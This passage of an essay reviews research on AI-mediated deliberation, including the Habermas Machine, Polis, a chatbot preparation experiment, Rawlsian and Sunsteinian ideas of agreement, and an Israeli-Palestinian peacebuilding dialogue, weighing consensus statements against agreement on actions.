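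Suppose the panel publishes the sentence "We believe that dying people should be able to choose, with strong safeguards," after nine of its twelve members rate it highly. Readers who see "we" will not know that Ruth refused to endorse it. If she campaigns against the bill next year, her opponents can tell her that her own panel settled the matter. Wichers reports a related fear from the philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra, that people will take AI-written statements to be unusually neutral and so examine them less critically.

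Tessler and colleagues have a good reply. They use "common ground" in the linguistic sense, meaning what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A group statement can record a settled disagreement instead of shared values. The group agrees on one thing, disagrees on another, and recognises the difference as legitimate. It could then use the text as an agenda for a vote or a negotiation. The panel could report that all twelve members want more hospice beds and that they are split seven to five on whether a person may choose when to die. Mouffe's objection would barely apply to that statement, because it includes both sides. Tessler and colleagues cite her when they describe this kind of statement.

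However, the Habermas Machine's developers are describing what such a system could write. They report that in their experiments it actually wrote statements of shared values in the first person plural. Nothing in its training rewarded it for describing a split accurately.

Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes to make the record of disagreement compulsory. Every draft would have to include a "tension" line that names the value conflicts still unresolved, as well as at least one minority critique. Among the drafts that qualify, the system would choose the statement *s* with the highest value of

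α·Endorse(*s*) + β·Coverage(*s*) + γ·Diversity(*s*) − δ·Erasure(*s*)

Endorse(*s*) is the predicted endorsement. Coverage measures how well the text reflects each cluster of opinions, and diversity measures this for minority clusters only. Erasure adds up the important critiques that the text omits. Each critique contributes its importance multiplied by one minus its similarity to the closest clause in the text. If Ruth's objection has an importance of 1 and the closest clause has a similarity of 0.3, it adds 0.7 to the erasure score. The weight δ determines how much predicted endorsement the system will give up to reduce erasure.

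This design gives weight to dissent, which the Habermas Machine's selection rule does not. Nobody has yet tried it on a real group, and people would have to choose the four weights. Zaghouani wants facilitators and participants' representatives to agree on limits for these weights before the discussion starts. The similarity scores are also a weak point. Programs that compare texts often rate a sentence and its denial as close in meaning, so a statement that dismissed Ruth's objection might count as including it.

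### What Habermas meant by agreement

Other critics argue that Habermas would not have wanted a machine that produces consensus. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but thinks a consensus generator raises problems about the nature of the agreement, moral inclusivity and the kind of rationality it assumes. According to Zaghouani's summary, Volpe holds that Habermas saw consensus as a precondition of the right kind of discussion, and did not want people to structure deliberation so that it ends in consensus.

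In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) develops the same distinction. Ruth and Daniel are deliberating only while each is open to the other's reasons, and in that sense both must be oriented towards agreement. Their discussion may still have been good even if they fail to agree. Palomo Hernández points to a 2022 article in which Habermas called consensus "unattainable" and claimed only that decisions following deliberation can be presumed rational. Both the result and the procedure that led to it must remain open to challenge. Palomo Hernández thinks the Habermas Machine meets neither requirement.

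This is a persuasive reading of Habermas's later work. His earlier work gives the machine's designers some support, since it treated mutual understanding as the built-in goal of speech. They also attributed to him only the view that agreement would emerge under idealised conditions. The machine could be useful even if its name is wrong, and it matters more whether a procedure aimed at agreement has room for people who don't reach it.

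Palomo Hernández argues that the design does not allow a session to end without agreement, and that such a session would count as a failure. The procedure always returns a winning text, because every ranking has a top entry. But members also rate how strongly they endorse the winner, and they can give it a low rating. In the session on compulsory voting, one of the five members still disagreed at the end. The designers wrote that "even after deliberation, a plurality of views may persist". In the follow-up paper, they describe the machine's texts as proposals that people can criticise, revise or reject.

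Wichers answers that acknowledging this possibility is different from designing for it. She is right about the experiments, which had no step for a group to reject all the drafts and declare itself divided. But that step would be easy to add, so her criticism applies more to one protocol than to AI mediation in general. She also contrasts the Habermas Machine with citizens' assemblies, which leave the final judgement to politicians and voters. However, nobody has yet given the machine a binding decision to make, and a parliament could treat its statements as advice, as it does an assembly's report.

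### Deliberation without argument

A more serious charge is that participants like Ruth and Daniel never answer each other's arguments. By Palomo Hernández's count, participants act only four times, twice to write and twice to evaluate drafts, and always alone. He studied the published design and did not observe anyone using the tool, but the design is enough to establish this.

Palomo Hernández compares AI mediation to the division of labour in factories, drawing on the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli's theory that automation splits a job into small tasks and makes each one cheaper. Participants keep the simple tasks of supplying and rating opinions, while the machine combines them. Participants no longer need to give reasons or respond to other people's, which are the skills that deliberation is meant to exercise. Using Mark Coeckelbergh's terms, Palomo Hernández says the participant becomes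 a "political patient" instead of a "political agent".

One critic of the Habermas Machine argues that deliberative democracy should give people a chance to ask what they ought to want. The machine works from members' opening paragraphs, so it treats their preferences as formed before the discussion. He calls its idea of fairness utilitarian, on the grounds that it adds up satisfied preferences. That description fits the machine's 2022 predecessor better than the machine itself, which holds a simulated election. But an election also starts from preferences that people already have.

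Palomo Hernández goes further and denies that an exchange of arguments can explain why participants changed their minds. He attributes the change to the machine imposing a potential agreement on them. The evidence does not support a claim that strong. The group statements contained reasons taken from the members' own paragraphs, so Ruth would read Daniel's argument there, though in the machine's words and mixed with other people's arguments. Nobody has tested whether those reasons or some less legitimate influence changed people's minds. Tessler and colleagues report that in surveys afterwards, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view and often reported learning about other viewpoints. These answers are some evidence against imposition, although people may not notice everything that influences them.

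Tessler and colleagues defend private participation by arguing that people are more candid when nobody can judge them. They concede that it may lose the trust, empathy and reciprocity that grow between people who meet, and that a policy everyone supports in principle can fail if the people carrying it out don't trust each other. They regard it as an open empirical question whether these bonds are needed for a good proposal or for its long-term acceptance. They also point out that most people affected by a decision never attend the assembly and so miss the benefits of meeting, while an AI system could include many more of them.

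One defence of consensus is that groups need some agreement before they can act. The *Science* study calls agreement "a prerequisite to act collectively". The writer Rob Horning, in a newsletter quoted in Manual do Usuário's *Máquinas de Habermas*, suggests that the process of producing common ground may do more to help people work together later than the resulting text does. If so, a machine that writes the text in seconds would let people skip the process that helps them. Horning gives no evidence for this.

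A simpler problem with the defence is that groups often act without agreeing on the substance. The panel could vote seven to five and send parliament a recommendation that Ruth thinks is wrong. She and Daniel would need to agree only that the vote was a fair way to decide. Tessler and colleagues call this kind of agreement "meta-consensus". The need to act together is a good reason to seek agreement on a procedure, but a much weaker reason to seek agreement on values.

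### Polis and consensus by counting

Polis is a free online tool that governments and civic groups, most famously in Taiwan, use to map public opinion. Unlike the Habermas Machine, its standard version uses no language model. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) describes how it works. Participants write comments of up to 140 characters on a topic set by the organisers. Other participants can agree, disagree or pass, but cannot reply. The software records the votes in a table, with a row for each participant and a column for each comment, scoring agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. It uses standard statistical methods to place people with similar voting patterns near each other and divide them into opinion groups. It calls the comments that received the most agree votes in each group "consensus comments".

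Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small city near Amsterdam, tried Polis once and gave it up. He told Connor that it had reported consensus although there were "no substantive connections between the statements", and he doubted that this was consensus, which he thinks people can reach only by talking in person. Connor attributes the mismatch to the software analysing only the votes, while the association's members read the comments for their content. If both camps on the assisted dying panel agreed that hospices need more beds and that the consultation was badly advertised, Polis could list both comments, but together they would not amount to a view about the bill.

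A list of popular comments may not describe any one person's position. Suppose five people vote on three comments, and each comment gets three agree votes. The votes can be spread so that nobody agrees with all three comments. Higher support guarantees some overlap when the list is short. If 90% of people agree with each of three comments, at least 70% must agree with all three. But with ten such comments, there could still be nobody who agrees with them all.

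The complaint comes from one user after one trial, and Connor found no other public criticism like it. Some supporters of Polis accept that it can supplement discussion but not replace it, and it is less open to criticism when used that way. In Taiwan, as Wichers notes, political actors still made the final judgement. Colin Megill, one of the founders, defends the ban on replies by saying that a few people write most of what appears on social media, while almost anyone can click to agree or disagree. He also gives a more technical reason, that leaving out replies produces a table that machines can analyse easily.

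More broadly, Connor criticises the developers for assuming that a consensus already exists and that political conflict merely obscures it. Christopher Small, the other founder, has described how removing the political manoeuvring and horse trading in Taiwan revealed ideas that could bring different sides together. An agonist would regard the manoeuvring and horse trading he wants to remove as a large part of politics.

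Tessler and colleagues agree that tools like Polis make little use of the content of people's comments, and see language models as the remedy. A model can at least turn scattered comments into a connected paragraph. The Polis team has experimented with this by having Anthropic's Claude summarise comments from a 2018 consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and then write new ones that were likely to win consensus. Connor expects such methods to create "illusions of consensus", generic statements that look like agreement because most people can accept them. The Dutch association could at least see that its list was incoherent, but a fluent paragraph built from the same votes would have been harder to doubt.

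### Helping people to argue

Most of these critics would still allow AI in politics. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* calls for AI that supports the human and relational side of deliberation. Wichers would let AI map conflicts and trade-offs without choosing a side. Her example is Team Mirai, a new Japanese party whose chatbot explained its proposals before the 2026 lower house election, answered more than 38,000 questions and collected over 6,000 suggestions. The chatbot helped the party find a disagreement among voters. Many wanted immediate relief from rising prices, but a significant minority doubted the tax cuts that other parties were promising. Team Mirai chose to represent the doubters, and voters could then judge that choice in the election, where the party won eleven seats.

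The best test so far of AI that prepares people to argue comes from the laboratory that built the Habermas Machine. The self-reflection experiment by Li, Revel and colleagues, published in October 2026, involved 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each person considered one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people to work, study or do community service to keep Medicaid health coverage, or letting the police use live facial recognition in public. They read a short neutral briefing and rated their agreement with the policy on a seven-point scale. They then spent seven minutes talking to a chatbot, writing down their thoughts in answer to set questions, or watching an unrelated video. Each group then discussed the policy by text for ten minutes without AI.

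The chatbot's instructions were to help people express their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. It had to keep its replies to two or three sentences and not praise, criticise or try to moderate anyone's position. The people who wrote alone answered questions on the same points, so comparing the two groups shows what the conversation added.

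The researchers measured the quality of the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, a scoring scheme based on Habermas's ideas. It covers seven features of a message, including how fully the message justifies a position, how it treats counterarguments and whether it responds to other people. A bare "I'm against it" scores lower than a message that acknowledges the advantages of facial recognition, explains why scanning everyone is too broad, and proposes targeted searches with a warrant.

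Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, and about 62% of the chatbot groups did better than the median video group. The chatbot groups also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had written alone, which showed no detectable improvement over the video groups. Among the 303 groups whose members started on opposing sides, the chatbot's advantage over the video was 0.38. The 88 one-sided groups showed no clear effect, but there were too few of them to rule out an effect as large as the one in the divided groups.

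The chatbot also changed when people reconsidered their views.

| Before the discussion | Groups | Changed their rating while preparing | Moved between for, neutral and against while preparing | Average change of opinion by the end (points) | Narrowing of the widest gap during discussion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 128 | 30.1% | 13.8% | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Writing alone | 132 | 23.0% | 7.4% | 0.76 | 0.45 |
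| Unrelated video | 131 | 17.4% | 6.4% | 0.79 | 0.37 |

By the end, people had moved about equally far in all three conditions, and the direction did not differ. The chatbot seems to have prompted some rethinking that would otherwise have happened later, in the discussion. Members of every kind of group also moved closer together, although no one had drafted a statement for them. Critics of consensus can accept this kind of convergence because it came from people talking to each other in a discussion that wasn't designed to produce it.

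One participant did what the critics hope for. The participant strongly opposed facial recognition throughout, giving it the lowest rating before the chatbot, after it and after the discussion. But during the discussion, the participant granted that the technology could help to catch criminals and find missing people, and explained why they still gave more weight to the risks to privacy. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it does not show how common such behaviour was.

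The effect on how people regarded their opponents was smaller and mostly faded. Just after the preparation, chatbot users reported understanding the other side's reasons better than either of the other groups did. After the discussion, the three groups answered most questions similarly, though chatbot users still reported somewhat more empathy than people who had written alone.

The scoring has weaknesses too. The main scorer was the same language model that ran the chatbot, so it may have favoured messages in a style that people had picked up from it. But a second Google model gave the groups similar scores, and the main scorer's totals for a sample of 108 messages correlated fairly well with human ratings, at 0.70. For respect towards the people affected by a policy, the main scorer and the human raters gave the same score to 73% of the relevant messages, but their scores were almost uncorrelated,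 which can happen when most messages get the same score. The index also isn't neutral between the critics and the optimists, because it gives points for trying to build consensus. A message that clearly explains why no compromise is acceptable loses those points.

The experiment did not compare the chatbot with an AI-drafted statement, so it cannot show that helping people to argue works better than helping them to agree. It also did not separate disputes about facts from disputes about values, or check whether any effects lasted beyond the session. The groups never had to make a decision. Ruth and Daniel might leave such a discussion with better arguments and a fairer picture of each other, but the panel would still have to tell parliament what to do about the bill.

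## The case for agreeing on actions and leaving values alone

Ruth and Daniel may never agree about whether a person's life is theirs to give up, but they could still agree on much of what the law should say. Some political theorists and lawyers think that people can share a decision without sharing the reasons for it, and that a mediator should therefore look for such decisions and leave the values alone. This would let the group act together even if neither side comes to find the other's reasons convincing, as the optimists hope both will. Versions of this view differ in what people have to share and in how long the agreement is likely to last.

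### Overlapping consensus and modus vivendi

The American philosopher John Rawls asked how a democracy could stay united when citizens hold incompatible beliefs about the meaning and purpose of life. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he argued that these differences are permanent in a free society and that only an oppressive state could impose one view on everyone. He therefore looked for a conception of justice that covers only a society's main political, social and economic institutions. An overlapping consensus exists when people with opposing religious and moral views all endorse that conception, each for their own moral reasons.

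Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, take an example from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. A Christian may support religious toleration because each person answers to God for their own beliefs, while a follower of John Stuart Mill supports it because ideas should compete freely. Ruth and Daniel could reach a similar overlapping consensus on freedom of conscience, Ruth because people answer to God for what they do and Daniel because it protects people's control over their own lives. Both would then agree that no nurse should have to take part in an assisted death, but they would still disagree about whether the law should allow assisted deaths.

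Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, an arrangement that people accept only because it serves their interests for now. The panel would reach one if Ruth accepted a narrow bill because she feared parliament would otherwise pass a wider one, and Daniel accepted it because he feared getting no bill at all. Rawls thought such arrangements were fragile because they depend on circumstances that can change. If an election gave Daniel's side a large majority, he would have little reason to keep to the bargain.

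That objection is stronger against a constitution than against a single law. Parliaments often amend laws, and doctors would still know what they could do during a ten-year truce over assisted dying. An overlapping consensus should be sturdier, but it is harder to reach. Dryzek and Niemeyer point out that the supporters of toleration in Waldron's example are all liberals of some kind. They think such a consensus becomes secure only as people's reasons grow more alike, which would bring back the need for shared values. Rawls conceded that an overlapping consensus is often obviously impossible until firmly held beliefs change.

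### Agreeing on a result without a theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thought that people who disagree about principles can often agree about particulars. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), he described how judges with different theories of law still decide cases together by agreeing on who wins and on a modest reason for it, and leaving the deeper justification open. He called this an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, people can agree to protect endangered species although some feel a duty to nature and others hope that one of the species will someday provide a medicine.

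While Rawls was more interested in the possibility that people who disagree about particular cases can agree on abstract principles, Sunstein advises staying at the lowest level of abstraction that can decide the case. He quotes Stephen Breyer on the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for American federal courts. The commission relied on past practice because it found good arguments on opposing sides and could not work out a rational scheme. Breyer suggested asking friends to rank all crimes by how much punishment each deserves, and said their lists would not match.

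Sunstein defends these agreements partly on practical grounds, because judges have many cases and little time. He also thinks they show respect, because people who must keep living together can settle a dispute without attacking each other's deepest commitments. The assisted dying panel could agree that every patient who asks for the drug must first see a specialist in palliative care, which treats pain and distress in people who are seriously ill. Ruth would hope that good care changed some patients' minds, and Daniel would want patients to choose with full information. They could tell parliament only that patients should know what care is available.

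Such an agreement gives little guidance when a new kind of case comes up. Suppose a patient asks for the drug in advance and then develops dementia, so no specialist can discuss the choice with her. Ruth and Daniel had different reasons for their rule, and those reasons now support opposite answers. Sunstein accepts that incompletely theorized agreements have "obvious disadvantages" and that courts sometimes need high-level principles.

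A more basic limit is that moving to particulars helps only when they are less contentious than the principles. Ruth objects to the prescription itself, so she and Daniel cannot reach agreement about it by getting more specific. They could agree on safeguards to apply if the bill passes, but not on whether to pass it.

Sunstein also uses the term for the reverse case, in which people share an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), he calls these agreements crucial to making constitutions, because people can agree on freedom of speech and argue about specific cases later. The sentence about dignity that a system might draft for the panel would be an agreement of this kind. Even if the members had made it ambiguous on purpose, somebody else would have to make the decision they had avoided.

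### Meta-consensus

Dryzek and Niemeyer separate three things a group can agree on: which values should come first, what a policy would do, and which policy to choose. They illustrate the difference with the Bloomfield Track, a disputed road through a rainforest in northern Australia. The people they call Pragmatists put the local community first, believed the road served it, and wanted to keep the road. The Optimists put the environment first but also wanted to keep the road, because they thought tourism would make more people care about the forest. Pragmatists and Optimists therefore had an incompletely theorized agreement. The Preservationists also put the environment first, but they expected the road to damage it and wanted the road closed.

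Each kind of agreement has a less demanding counterpart, which Dryzek and Niemeyer call meta-consensus. They mean agreement about which values, beliefs and options are legitimate, while Tessler and colleagues use the word for agreement on a fair procedure. If the panel reached meta-consensus in Dryzek and Niemeyer's sense, Ruth would accept that control over one's own death is reasonable to care about, and Daniel would accept the same about protecting life, but neither would have to change their vote. In *The Ends of Deliberation* (2007), Niemeyer and Dryzek treat meta-consensus as something authentic deliberation ought to produce, which would give a mediator a goal other than high endorsement.

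A meta-consensus can also concern how the options relate to one another, which can make majority votes more consistent. Suppose all the members see the choice as a line that runs from no assisted dying, through a three-month limit and a six-month limit, to a law with no time limit. Each member has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. These preferences are called single-peaked. If everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the same line, majority votes between pairs of options cannot go round in a circle, and no option can beat the favourite of a member in the middle. But a member who thought any time limit arbitrary might prefer both ends of the line to anything between them. With enough members like that, the votes could go round in a circle.

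A citizens' jury of twelve people considered five options for the Bloomfield Track. At the start, no option was the first choice of more than four jurors, but by the end seven wanted the road closed. The jurors had also become more aware that the needs of the community and the forest could be compatible. Accepting each other's values made the choice clearer, but they did not settle on a compromise, and five still preferred other options.

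In the Bloomfield case, hardly anyone was hostile to the other side's values. Dryzek and Niemeyer's harder example is a dialogue about HIV policy in Colorado in the 1990s. A human mediator brought together 60 to 70 people, including gay activists, people with AIDS, and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. They met monthly and later weekly. One activist refused to move the plan forward until the group had discussed treating AIDS as a public health issue rather than a moral one, but the Christians saw it as entirely a moral issue.

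Both sides wanted less suffering and death from the beginning, but this shared interest did not end the deadlock. They made progress after each side realised it was not going to change the other's values. In their written agreement, they said that prevention had to suit communities with "a range of moral perspectives". The activists agreed to moral education in schools, and the Christians agreed to sexually explicit material aimed at the gay community, although each side still found the other's measure objectionable. The Christians continued to believe that the state should deny gay people legal protection.

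This is the most encouraging example of agreeing on actions, because the participants rejected each other's values and still produced a plan. But it is a single case, and much of what Dryzek and Niemeyer report comes from the mediator's own account. The participants also met over many sessions, whereas the Habermas Machine takes about fifteen minutes per question. Ruth might regard a law that permits killing as a different matter from a leaflet she finds offensive. Dryzek and Niemeyer add that every meta-consensus excludes some values, so Mouffe's question about who is left out applies here too.

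### A process with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

From April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used AI to look for statements they could all support. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) ran the process with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of peacebuilding organisations in the region, and describe it in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*. After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, trust had weakened even among peacebuilders, and many doubted that a joint dialogue could achieve anything.

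The organisers divided the participants into Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel, who may not fully identify with either of the other groups. Each group held its own dialogue before all three held a joint one. Because of the imbalance of power between the sides, the organisers asked the Israeli Jews to go first, which meant starting without any encouraging signals from the others.

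In all four dialogues, participants answered open questions anonymously on Remesh, an online platform, and voted on a sample of one another's answers. Software estimated how each person would have voted on the rest, and the organisers picked out the answers likely to have support across groups. A language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series then extracted the distinct ideas and drafted a short statement for each, keeping the participants' own words where it could. Native speakers checked the drafts against the original answers. In the final vote, every participant rated and ranked every statement, and the organisers counted the votes without AI.

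To guard against bias, representatives of both sides also jointly reviewed the wording of the questions before participants saw them, the drafted statements before the final vote, and the results afterwards. The technical team was mostly American and British but included Israelis and Palestinians.

AI mainly saved time. Konya and colleagues estimate that the model drafted in a few hours what can take negotiators months, so each dialogue needed only a few weeks. Machine translation let people join the joint dialogue in Hebrew, Arabic or English, though nobody checked the live translations of their answers.

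*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) distinguishes AI that discovers consensus among positions people have written from AI that generates consensus statements, which risks replacing their deliberation. The peacebuilders' process is closer to discovery, because the model was supposed to draft only from ideas that participants had already written and supported. The Habermas Machine, by contrast, could suggest measures to raise turnout that no member had mentioned.

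### Ranking statements by their weakest support

The groups differed in size, so a simple count would have given the largest one the most influence. Konya and colleagues instead used max-min agreement, which scores a statement by its level of support in the group that supports it least. If a(*s*, *G*) is the share of group *G* that agrees with statement *s*, the score is

a_min(*s*) = the smallest value of a(*s*, *G*) across all the groups

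Suppose 60 Israeli Jews, 40 Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and 20 Palestinian citizens of Israel vote on two statements. The numbers are invented.

| | Israeli Jews | Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza | Palestinian citizens of Israel | All participants | Max-min score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 57 of 60 (95%) | 36 of 40 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 87.5% | 60% |
| Statement B | 45 of 60 (75%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 77.5% | 75% |

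A wins a simple count, but B has the higher max-min score. The max-min rule prevents two groups from outvoting the third. It also makes small groups very influential, since one person in a group of twenty can move that group's figure by five points. The rule protects only the groups the organisers defined, so a minority inside one of them has no special weight.

To choose which answers to pass to the model, the organisers also used a method from Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that shows a note only if people on different sides find it helpful. The method estimates how much a statement appeals to people regardless of their side. The organisers added it because a max-min score across many subgroups, such as age groups, could exclude a promising answer due to one inaccurate estimate.

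### Justifying an attack and explaining it

In the separate dialogues, the organisers asked each group about its "red lines", things that people on either side must not say or do if talks are to continue. One red line the Israeli Jews set for the other side was justifying the October 7 attack. A small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders then met to review the results, and some worried that this rule would stop people from discussing why the attack had happened.

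They settled the problem by distinguishing between justifying the attack, which meant claiming it was morally right, and explaining it, which meant analysing its causes. Justifying it remained forbidden, but explaining it was allowed. People could then begin a difficult remark by saying that they would not justify an act but could explain it. This let them discuss causes without first agreeing on who was to blame. The distinction came from people talking to each other, not from the language model.

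The red lines also gave the groups some reason to trust one another. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had independently said they would not talk of deporting Palestinians. Other red lines matched less closely. The Palestinians also objected to regarding the Israeli army as moral, and the closest Israeli commitment was not to harm Palestinian civilians, which someone could keep while still thinking the army moral.

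### What the peacebuilders agreed on

Around 120 people took part in the joint dialogue. Konya and colleagues published ten of its statements, each with at least 84% support in every group. The demands to world leaders had at least 90% support.

| Statement (shortened) | Addressed to | Support in the least supportive group |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | World leaders | 92% |
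| Recognise both sides' trauma | World leaders | 90% |
| Create an international fund to prepare a comprehensive solution | World leaders | 93% |
| Include civil society in peacebuilding talks | World leaders | 94% |
| Form a global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | World leaders | 93% |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | Residents | 93% |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | Residents | 84% |
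| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate peace | Residents | 92% |
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | Residents | 96% |
| Create a regional coalition against violence and extremism | Residents | 92% |

Participants cared most about the ceasefire and the hostages. The organisers gave a statement one point when a participant ranked it first, half a point for second place, a third for third, and so on, then averaged the scores across the groups. The demand about the ceasefire and the hostages scored 0.88, while the other four scored between 0.27 and 0.33. A score of 0.88 means that at least three-quarters of participants, on average across the groups, ranked it first.

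The demand fits the idea that people can share a decision without sharing reasons. One person might want a ceasefire mainly to bring the hostages home, and another mainly to end the killing in Gaza. But the published results do not include people's reasons, and all three groups had already said in the separate dialogues that they valued peace, equality and human life. These participants may have agreed on actions because they already agreed on much else.

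The participants were also unusual in that all of them had chosen to work for peace before the process started. Konya and colleagues warn against treating the results as the views of Israelis or Palestinians in general. The process may have helped allies work together again after they had stopped trusting each other, which is useful but easier than reconciling people who want to defeat each other.

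The percentages are harder to interpret because the organisers chose which results to publish. The joint dialogue covered several topics, but they released statements on only two, and only those meant for outside audiences. They withheld the rest to keep people from using them to deepen the conflict. That is a sensible precaution in a war, but readers cannot tell how many statements failed or what they were about. The 84% is the lowest figure among the published statements, so it does not measure how much the participants agreed overall.

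There was also no control group. Konya and colleagues call their work a case study, not research, and accept that they cannot separate the effects of the AI from those of the sequence of dialogues, the joint reviews or the mediators' skill. A ceasefire and the release of hostages might have won 90% support in a simple email poll of the same people. The process may have mattered more for getting them to take part together than for finding out what they thought.

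The demands to world leaders also leave the final political terms open. They include a fund to prepare "a comprehensive solution" but no proposals on borders, Jerusalem or refugees. The statements to residents go a little further. Support was highest for the right of both peoples to self-determination, which is compatible with many political arrangements, and lowest for ending the occupation and settlement expansion, which would require a specific change from one side. But being specific did not always reduce support, since the ceasefire demand was specific too. Konya and colleagues accept that methods based only on agreement may favour bland statements, and they suggest measuring how concrete a statement is as well as how widely people support it.

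In *Argumentation for Common Ground*, Cavatorta and Rago (2026) represent a peace agreement as a set of clauses and a citizen's reasoning as a network of arguments for and against each clause. In their invented example, an Israeli wants Palestinians to recognise Israel and opposes a freeze on settlement building, while a Palestinian wants the freeze and opposes recognition. The two support none of the same clauses, but both prefer an agreement with both clauses to the present situation. A mediator who looked only for clauses that both support would miss this agreement.

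Cavatorta and Rago tested the method on existing survey data, some of it from nationally representative samples, so their evidence does not come only from peacebuilders. But they did not ask people to negotiate. The method also assumes that gaining a clause people want can make up for accepting one they oppose. Experiments on sacred values give reason to doubt this.

### AI that proposes compromises or reports deadlock

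In *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View*, Bhattacharyya, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain the difference between consensus and compromise with the example of a household choosing dinner. One member wants chicken, another beef and another lamb. Their consensus is that dinner should include meat. To settle what to cook, they can compromise by eating the chicken tonight, because it is in the fridge, and leaving the beef and lamb for another day.

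The researchers used Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, to write compromises between pairs of people with contrasting views on how to make public places safer or more welcoming. Another model scored how closely each proposal matched the feelings expressed in each view, and the system used the scores to revise the proposal. The researchers call a proposal "empathically neutral" when the two scores are equal, and they treat a smaller gap as better. By that measure, a proposal that scored 0.2 for both views would beat one that scored 0.8 and 0.7, even though it would match neither view well, so neutrality alone is not enough to identify a good compromise.

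Fifty participants each rated five proposals for several pairs of views. Two proposals came from the method with feedback, one came from step-by-step prompting, one came from a single prompt, and one was the opposing view. The two made with feedback were the first choice in 37% and 40% of cases, compared with 18% for step-by-step prompting, 5% for the single prompt, and 0% for the opposing view.

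But the participants judged the options from a viewpoint the researchers had assigned them, so nobody had to give up anything in a dispute of their own. The disagreements were also mild. In one, a person who felt safe among close neighbours suggested more streetlights, and another wanted security and cameras in a local park. The system proposed that neighbours run evening activities in the park, which both could probably accept without giving up a principle. Bhattacharyya and colleagues leave ethical and policy disagreements to future work.

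*AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) tests mediators on simulated agents, not people. The fastest mediator took about five rounds on average to reach a result and the slowest about 42, although they differed only in their prompts and in how they used the language model. Under some rules for the agents' behaviour, a number of runs had not settled after 10,000 rounds.

Other systems treat a failure to agree as a useful result. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for policymakers in which language models play people with a stake in a policy. The system creates characters with different backgrounds and values, who make proposals and object to each other's arguments. An objection that nobody answers counts as conceded. The system then reports which proposals survived and how each one looks from several ethical points of view. If the characters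 still disagree, the report gives the reasons for each position instead of a single recommendation. *EJAI* (2026) applies a similar idea to disputes over data centres, giving two AI characters the same evidence and summarising their exchange in a table.

The tests of KITA AI used past and altered policy scenarios, with no human participants. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that its output carries the biases of the underlying models and is not a consultation with the population. They also note that later stages cannot restore a viewpoint missing from the original set of characters. If the system did not create a character who objected to assisted dying as Ruth does, its report could describe an agreement that the real panel would never reach.

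## Whether methods that settle interests also settle values

To agree on actions, each side usually accepts something it dislikes to get something it wants more. AI mediators are good at proposing such trades, but most of the evidence for this comes from disputes over money, goods and convenience. The assisted dying panel also has to establish facts and deal with a clash of values, and a method that works for one of these tasks may fail at another.

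### Pooling what people know

Suppose each panel member knows something the others don't. Ruth has seen doctors miss depression in dying patients, a second member has read official reports from a country where assisted dying is legal, and a third knows how long local patients wait to see a specialist. The panel needs all of this, but people in groups tend to talk about what everyone already knows. Psychologists study this problem with hidden-profile tasks, in which each person's share of the facts favours the wrong option and the group can find the right one only by combining the shares.

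In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) gave a task of this kind to 1,475 people in 281 groups. Five members of each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each city had ten facts, which the researchers scored as 1 if favourable, −1 if unfavourable and 0 if neutral. On the full set of facts, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But in every member's own briefing, Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron only 1 or 2.

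Some groups had no help, and some saw a short reminder to share everything they knew. Others had a facilitator, either an untrained person or GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds and replied when someone addressed it. Neither kind of facilitator had any information about the cities. Their job was to make sure everyone spoke and to keep track of the pros and cons.

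| Share of groups in which... | No help | Reminder | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| the facts mentioned favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| the group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more of the thirty facts than groups without help, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. The AI seems to have done this by drawing in quiet members, since 68% of its messages addressed a particular person, compared with 25% of the human facilitators'.

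The decisions did not improve, as the differences in how often groups chose Eldoron are small enough to be due to chance. By the researchers' scoring, the facts mentioned in 63% of the AI-facilitated groups pointed to Eldoron, yet only 23% of those groups chose it. Facts about Myloria, which looked best in everyone's briefing, were more strongly linked to the final choice than facts about Eldoron.

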